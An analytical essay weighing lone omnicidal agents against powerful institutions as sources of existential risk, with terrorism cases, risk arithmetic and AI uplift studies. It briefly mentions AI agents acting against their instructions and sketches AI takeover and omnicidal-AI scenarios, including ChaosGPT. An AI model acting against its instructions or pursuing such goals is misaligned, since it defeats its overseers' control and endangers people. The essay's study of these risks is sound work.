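Luke Kemp, a researcher on societal collapse at the Cambridge centre (CSER), shifted the blame from bad people to organizations in a 2021 article for BBC Future, "Agents of Doom". CSER advertised the article with a line in which he traced nuclear weapons, climate change and dangerous new technologies to a single source, "secretive, unchecked, power". Nobody can build a nuclear arsenal in a backyard, and one household's habits do not noticeably change the climate. Only very large organizations, such as arms industries, fossil fuel companies and big technology firms, have the money and time to create dangers on that scale, and they keep the profits while everyone else shares the risk.

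Kemp extended the case in his 2025 book *Goliath's Curse*, a history of how societies collapse. According to its publisher, Penguin, he argues that inequality and concentrated power weakened past empires from within before an outside shock ended them. In a newspaper interview that the Burlington Gazette reprinted, he said of today's dangers that "this is not about all of humanity creating these threats". Torres had written in 2016 that "we" caused climate change and multiplied the existential risks, as if the whole species were responsible, whereas Kemp would ask which people were.

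In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as possible, FJehn writes that the United States and Russia hold almost 90 percent of all nuclear weapons, and that the United States, China and the European Union have produced more than half of all human carbon dioxide emissions to date. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek, build the most powerful AI models, because few others can afford the computers and electricity. FJehn concludes that terrorist groups are a far smaller threat today than the investor Peter Thiel or Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, together with the institutions behind them.

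The figures show who has the capacity to do great harm, but not who is likely to do it. They also identify who is responsible more clearly for some dangers than for others. The United States and Russia decide whether to use their own warheads, but oil companies sell fuel that billions of people choose to burn, so responsibility for climate change is more widely spread. Finally, the figures describe how concentrated that capacity is now, while Torres warned about technologies that might become cheap enough for small groups to use. FJehn accepts that some routes to catastrophe may come within an individual's reach.

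FJehn wants to spread power more widely and make decisions more democratic, while Turchin wanted fewer agents. These remedies also seem to conflict, but sharing control over a weapon is different from spreading the weapon. An American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent. A law requiring several other officials to agree would spread control over that decision without giving anyone else the power to order a strike. Publishing the design of a dangerous pathogen would also spread power, but it would create the agents Torres feared. Kemp's argument supports only the first kind of sharing.

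### Error, or a risk that people knowingly accept?

Torres answered Kemp in a conference chapter, *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (2023), which sorts dangerous agents by their aims as well as their motives. They may aim to kill a large part of humanity, destroy civilization, set off global violence or an apocalyptic war, or cause extinction. This improves on the 2016 version. Aum Shinrikyo expected to survive its world war, so it failed the doomsday button test, but it easily fits the third aim.

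Torres then asks who would be most responsible if a global catastrophe had happened, and presents Kemp's agents of doom as an alternative way to view the danger. They propose combining the two approaches, since humanity will have to deal with both kinds of agent. That seems right, because a person who wants a catastrophe may have no power to cause it, while an organization may make one likely even if nobody in it wants that. But Kemp's organizations don't fit the new scheme, since an oil company or an AI developer has none of the four aims.

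Some powerful people and institutions fit under what Torres called error in 2016, such as the government in Torres's example that misjudges how many nuclear missiles it can safely fire. Fossil fuel companies are harder to place because they did not need to miscalculate anything to cause harm. According to the notes to Kemp's interview on the podcast The Great Simplification, these companies knew of predictions of climate change in the 1980s. Torres avoided this difficulty in 2016 by classing climate change separately, as an accidental by-product of industry, which left it without an agent.

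AI companies illustrate the difficulty. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed a 2023 statement that AI might cause human extinction, and went on building it. *The Perfect Apocalypse* (Bryant, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Anthropic safety researcher Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within a decade at more than 10 percent. If a company accepts a chance like that and the worst happens, its own staff will have foreseen the outcome, so "accident" describes it poorly, though better than "terror" does.

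A third category, knowingly accepted risk, would describe such cases better. Criminal law has a similar category, recklessness, which lies between intention and carelessness. The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. Better information and training can prevent mistakes, but they do little to restrain someone who knows the danger and has decided to go ahead. Legal liability, regulation or an agreement among competitors might restrain them.

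Putting an agent in this category should not settle whether it is to blame. An AI company may believe that less careful rivals would build the same systems anyway, and that its involvement makes disaster less likely. It might be right, but the claim is convenient for every company in the race, and they cannot all be more careful than the others.

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, and Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at Toronto, classify the risks differently. Their 2025 paper, *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, covers catastrophes in which AI helps to kill all or almost all humans. They call a catastrophe unintentional if no intent to kill lay behind it. Otherwise, they classify it by whether the intent belonged to a state, an institution, an individual or an AI. A case that fits several categories goes into the first one on that list, so they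 classify it under an AI's intent only when no state, institution or individual also intended the killing.

For Critch and Tsimerman, omnicide can be intentional even if no one meant to kill everyone. They borrow the legal doctrine of transferred intent, under which someone who means to murder one person and kills a crowd has murdered the crowd. In their example of omnicide by states, governments program fleets of drones to strike back whenever a rival crosses a line, and each response triggers a larger one until almost everyone is dead. Torres would call this an error that grew out of lesser violence, because no leader wanted it. Counting it as intentional, as Critch and Tsimerman do, puts far more responsibility on governments.

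Companies that gamble get the opposite treatment, because a catastrophe counts as unintentional if nobody means to kill anyone, however well the people in charge understood the risk. Critch and Tsimerman set out to say who, if anyone, is primarily responsible, but they divide only the intentional cases by agent, so their classification doesn't identify Kemp's organizations. One could divide the unintentional cases too, by who knew of the danger and could have stopped it, but some would still have no clear culprit. In Critch and Tsimerman's example, machines gradually take over the economy and politics, farming becomes less profitable than covering the land with solar panels, and most people starve. Many people see it coming, but by the time they protest, they no longer have the power to stop it.

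## Who would destroy humanity, and who could

Whether to worry more about lone destroyers or powerful institutions depends on how many people would end humanity if they could, and how many have the means to do it. Nobody has measured either number. Torres's Bulletin article shows how much even small numbers could matter.

### The arithmetic of the button

Torres imagines a world of 10 billion people in which only 500 have a doomsday button, and each has a 1 percent chance of pressing it by accident in any decade. The chance that one holder gets through the decade without an accident is 0.99, so the chance that all 500 do is 0.99<sup>500</sup>, or about 0.7 percent. Disaster is therefore about 99 percent likely. The same formula gives very different answers for other inputs:

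| People with a button | Chance that each presses it | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 percent per decade, by accident | 99.3 percent |
| 500 | 0.01 percent per decade, by accident | 4.9 percent |
| 500 | one in a million, on purpose | 0.05 percent |
| 10 million | one in a million, on purpose | more than 99.99 percent |

Torres gives no source for the 1 percent. If the figure were a hundred times smaller, the risk would fall from near-certain doom to about one in twenty per decade, which still adds up to 39 percent over a century. The one-in-a-million figure for deliberate use is a guess too. If it is roughly right, deliberate destroyers add very little risk while only a few hundred people have the means, but a great deal once millions do.

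The formula assumes that the holders act independently, but people who share equipment or training may make the same mistake. If one faulty part had a 1 percent chance of setting off all 500 buttons together, and nothing else could set them off, the risk would be 1 percent instead of 99 percent. People also learn from each other's near misses, so the rate may fall over time.

The deliberate cases assume that holders are no more likely than anyone else to want humanity dead. But someone who wants to press a button will try harder to get one. If such people were a thousand times as likely as others to obtain a button, about one holder in a thousand would be willing to press it, and 500 holders would give a 39 percent chance of disaster. Background checks at laboratories and military bases lower that chance.

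The most unrealistic assumption is that the button always works. A laboratory accident usually harms a few people or nobody. If only one accident in 10,000 led to extinction, Torres's 500 people would pose a risk of about 0.05 percent per decade. The calculation shows why handing out such buttons would be dangerous, but it can't establish that any real technology resembles one.

### Who would want to

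One of Torres's 2018 papers, in *Aggression and Violent Behavior*, lists real people who had expressed, often intensely, a wish to kill everyone. The list provides some of the evidence that the 2016 paper lacked. Eric Harris, for example, wrote in his diaries that he wanted to kill mankind, so his hatred extended beyond his classmates.

The philosopher Simon Knutsson objected that the list leaves out people who secretly want everyone dead, and people whose moral views imply that killing everyone would be right, whether or not they have noticed. Torres had looked for such views mainly among negative utilitarians. Knutsson pointed out that classical utilitarianism, which counts happiness as well as suffering, might also favor killing everyone if that allowed happier beings to spread beyond Earth. This might not be an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's definition, since intelligent life from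 Earth would continue. Knutsson suggested that an author start by checking what their own morality implies.

These objections show that the list could be too short, but it could also be too long, because many people who express such a wish would never act on it. *The desire to end the world*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes how its author hated kindergarten and dreamed that a nuclear war would destroy it. A passing wish like that is dangerous if the person has a button that takes a second to press. It matters much less if the weapon takes years to build, because the wish has to last that long. The doomsday button test therefore overstates how many people would carry out a real attack.

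The security analyst Zachary Kallenborn and the terrorism scholar Gary Ackerman, who also co-wrote the 2008 handbook chapter on nuclear terrorism, think that at least a handful of the world's eight billion people almost certainly want to exterminate humanity. But in *Existential Terrorism* (2023), they argue that an attack on that scale is much harder for one person than for a group, whose members usually need to share the aim. Despair or delusion can motivate an individual, but a group needs an ideology that its members can teach each other, and few ideologies call for extinction.

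Kallenborn and Ackerman find three beliefs that could plausibly lead people to seek human extinction. Some groups believe that destroying a corrupt world will bring in a better one. Some radical environmentalists think the biosphere needs to be rid of people, and a contributor to the *Earth First! Journal* called in 1989 for research on a virus that would kill only humans. The third is strong negative utilitarianism, although Kallenborn and Ackerman knew of no violent group that had openly adopted it. Even within these traditions, many people want something short of extinction. For example, an environmental group called RISE planned to kill off humanity and then repopulate the Earth with its own members.

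A bombing in California two years later came closer to the philosophical motive. On May 17, 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus drove a car bomb to a fertility clinic in Palm Springs and died in the explosion, which injured four other people, according to CBS News. The Justice Department, in *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support* (2025), attributed the attack to a belief that people should not be born without their consent and that "non-existence is best". Bartkus was suicidal and thought that nobody should exist, so he came closer than most terrorists to meeting Torres's two conditions. But someone can object to births without wanting to kill the living, and he chose a clinic that helps people have children.

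If the allegations are true, Bartkus took part in an ordinary conspiracy, and AI seems to have played a small role in it. According to the affidavit, records from an AI chat application show that he used it to research explosives that winter. The Justice Department does not describe the answers he received or say whether he could have found the same information elsewhere. Prosecutors also accused a man who shared his beliefs of shipping him chemicals, staying at his home for two weeks and running experiments with him there.

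### Did Aum Shinrikyo want the world to end?

Aum Shinrikyo is the usual example of a group that had both an apocalyptic creed and the money to act on it. Torres wrote that it tried to set off a world war, and Kallenborn and Ackerman agree. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, in *Destroying the World to Save It*, likewise presents its leader, Shoko Asahara, as a guru trying to make his own prophecy come true. But Ian Reader, a specialist in Japanese religion, lists the idea that Aum was trying to bring about a final war among the errors in intelligence reports on the group (*Spectres and shadows*, 2002).

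Mark Juergensmeyer, the sociologist whom Torres cites on apocalyptic belief, interviewed members after the Tokyo attack. Juergensmeyer (2000) recounts in *Terror in the Mind of God* that Asahara had predicted his followers would survive Armageddon and "create a new and transcendent human world". A former member, whom Juergensmeyer calls Takeshi Nakamura, suggested that Asahara ordered the attack because he wanted to rule Japan like a king, because he felt trapped by police investigations and wanted to go out with a bang, and because he wanted to look like a savior whose prophecies came true. None of these motives requires a world war, let alone human extinction. But Nakamura was guessing, since he had joined only two months before the attack and knew nothing of the plan.

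Other evidence also points to local grievances. The World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline* lists a failed 1990 biological attack meant to punish Tokyo voters for rejecting the group. But it also records that Aum had come to believe that mass destruction was needed to purify the world. Asahara taught that killing scoundrels or people living in an evil society could be a mercy, because an early death would spare them worse karma. A future leader could extend that doctrine to everyone. Whether or not Aum was trying to start a war, it did not extend the doctrine that far, since it expected to survive.

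Justin Meggitt, a scholar of religion at Cambridge, doubts that researchers should speak of apocalyptic terrorism. In *The Problem of Apocalyptic Terrorism* (2020), he argues that they use the term inconsistently and wrongly assume that apocalyptic belief always dominates a group's other beliefs. In a shorter essay, *The study of terrorism and the problem of "apocalyptic"*, he notes that people may hold such beliefs superficially or only from time to time. Groups are often most violent when the belief is fading and members are starting to leave. Jehovah's Witnesses have expected the end of the world for generations without attacking anyone.

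Meggitt's argument weakens Torres's forecast that apocalyptic violence will grow as apocalyptic belief spreads, because the number of believers is a poor guide to the number of attackers. It also helps explain why Torres reached different verdicts on the Islamic State within four months. If a group's commitment to its prophecies rises and falls, the button test might give different results for the same group from one year to the next. The argument doesn't rule out that some group will seek human extinction.

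### Who would be able to

Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that terrorists are extremely unlikely to cause existential harm in the near to medium term. In one of the three ways they describe, an existential attack, terrorists would cause the catastrophe themselves or provoke states into causing it, for example by tricking nuclear powers into a war. Kallenborn and Ackerman think biotechnology is the only existing source of weapons that terrorists could plausibly make and use for this purpose, and a disease able to kill everyone would have to overcome both natural barriers and the human response. Aum had laboratories, money and trained scientists, and sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but its subway attack killed 13 people by Kallenborn and Ackerman's count.

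Terrorists could also act as "existential spoilers" by sabotaging humanity's defense against some other danger. If an asteroid were heading for Earth, a saboteur could kill everyone by disabling the mission to deflect it. Such sabotage takes much less skill than a direct attack, but it works only if the asteroid is already coming and there is no time for a second mission.

In the remaining case, which Kallenborn and Ackerman call systemic harm, terrorists unintentionally make a catastrophe more likely. A large attack might distract governments from other dangers, or lead them to build a surveillance state that a dictator later takes over. A government might also remove the safeguards from a superintelligence so it could hunt down the attackers.

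This matters for Torres's argument because the button test excludes terrorists who want their own people to survive. Such terrorists could still cause systemic harm, and some might become spoilers, such as environmentalists who sabotage a project to cool the planet because they think it harms nature. The people Torres sets aside could contribute to a catastrophe, but only if governments reacted badly or another danger was already close. Kallenborn and Ackerman's estimate of the overall risk is a judgment, since no such attack has succeeded. In a University at Albany interview, *Assessing The Risks of Existential Terrorism and AI* (Stone, 2023), Ackerman said the threat was not something he "would lose sleep over at the moment".

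*Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) uses a mathematical model to compare strong and weak actors. It treats a biological attack as a chain of steps that must all succeed. Actors with more power, meaning resources and skill, have a better chance at each step, but weak actors far outnumber strong ones. In the model, a successful attack would probably come from a powerful actor, but weak actors quickly become the more likely source as the number of steps falls.

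Suppose, for example, that 10,000 weak actors each have a 10 percent chance of succeeding at each step of an attack, while 10 strong actors each have a 90 percent chance. If everyone tries an attack with five steps, the expected number of successes is 10,000 × 0.1<sup>5</sup>, or 0.1, among the weak and 10 × 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 5.9, among the strong. If the attack has two steps, the expected number is 100 among the weak and about 8 among the strong.

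This supports Kemp's focus on large organizations if strong and weak actors are equally willing to try. Torres argued that they are not, because states want to survive. If the strong actors in the example were a hundred times less likely to try the five-step attack, their expected successes would fall to about 0.06, below the 0.1 for the weak. Counting accidents reverses the result again, since they require no wish to do harm and happen most easily in organizations that already have the dangerous material. So the model supports Kemp on error, but the answer on terror depends on how willing each kind of actor is.

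Bioterrorism has been rare, and people disagree about why. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that technical difficulty has been the main obstacle and that large numbers of people would try to cause a catastrophe if the technology were widely available. But attacks would also be rare if few people wanted to carry them out, so their rarity alone can't show which explanation is right. Most adults in rich countries can get hold of a car and could kill several strangers with it, yet very few do, which is some evidence that willingness is scarce. But a weapon that could kill everyone might need only one willing user, which is why the post favors making such weapons harder to obtain, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

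### What AI adds

AI could make the chain easier to complete. Researchers use the word uplift for the extra ability to do harm that a person gains from an AI system. In the five-step example, doubling a weak actor's chance at one step would double their overall chance of success. Doubling it at every step would multiply the overall chance by 32, raising the expected number of successes among the 10,000 weak actors from 0.1 to about 3. Strong actors would gain much less, because they already succeed at most steps. But an AI that can explain every step may still be unable to obtain materials or do work by hand, and one very hard step can stop an attacker who finds the others easy.

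Controlled studies from 2025 found that AI models helped people more with planning than with laboratory work. In a trial described in Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, small groups drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. People with only the internet averaged 25 percent, and those who also had the model, with its safeguards removed, averaged 63 percent. Anthropic released the model under stricter protections as a precaution, saying it could no longer rule out the need for them.

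In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt laboratory tasks with the internet alone or with AI models as well. About 5 percent of the AI group completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with about 7 percent of the others, a difference of one person. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. From the pooled results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have helped a good deal or not at all. The trial suggests that hands-on skill was still a barrier for beginners in mid-2025. It is weak evidence about trained biologists, and newer models are much more capable.

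An AI that finds flaws in software can help attackers exploit them, but it can also help defenders fix them first. If AI doubled the number of known flaws and attackers still exploited the same share, they would exploit twice as many. Even then, a cyberattack would probably threaten humanity only if it set off something worse, such as a nuclear war.

### When a person supplies the goal

AI might become dangerous in human hands before it has goals of its own. The usual argument about a hostile superintelligence requires a machine that is highly capable, makes its own plans and understands how power would help it carry them out. But a person or government could supply the plans and that understanding, and use the machine only for its skill. An intelligence agency might direct such an AI to break into foreign networks and manipulate the public until nobody could resist the agency. This could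 happen sooner because it requires less of the machine, and making the AI obedient would not prevent it.

The argument is a good reason to work on misuse now, but it doesn't show that misuse is the greater danger. A human controller can direct only a limited number of machines at once, and has to send orders and move money in ways that others might detect. Most people who wanted power would also want people left to rule over, so stagnation is a more likely result than extinction. The time between capable tools and AIs that plan for themselves may also be short. AI agents already carry out long tasks with little supervision, and some have acted against their instructions.

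Someone who did want human extinction might try to give an AI that goal. In 2023 somebody created ChaosGPT, an early AI agent, with the explicit goal of destroying the world. It failed, and its creator may have meant it as a joke or a demonstration, so it is weak evidence of a wish to kill everyone. But it shows that a person can deliberately give an AI an omnicidal goal. Kallenborn and Ackerman point out that a terrorist who built a superintelligence could ignore the research on making it safe. How many people could build one depends on the resources required. If a laptop and an internet connection were enough, almost anyone could be a threat. If it takes a huge data center, Kallenborn and Ackerman worry more about a radicalized computer scientist who already has access to one, and governments would learn more by vetting the staff of a few companies than by watching the public.
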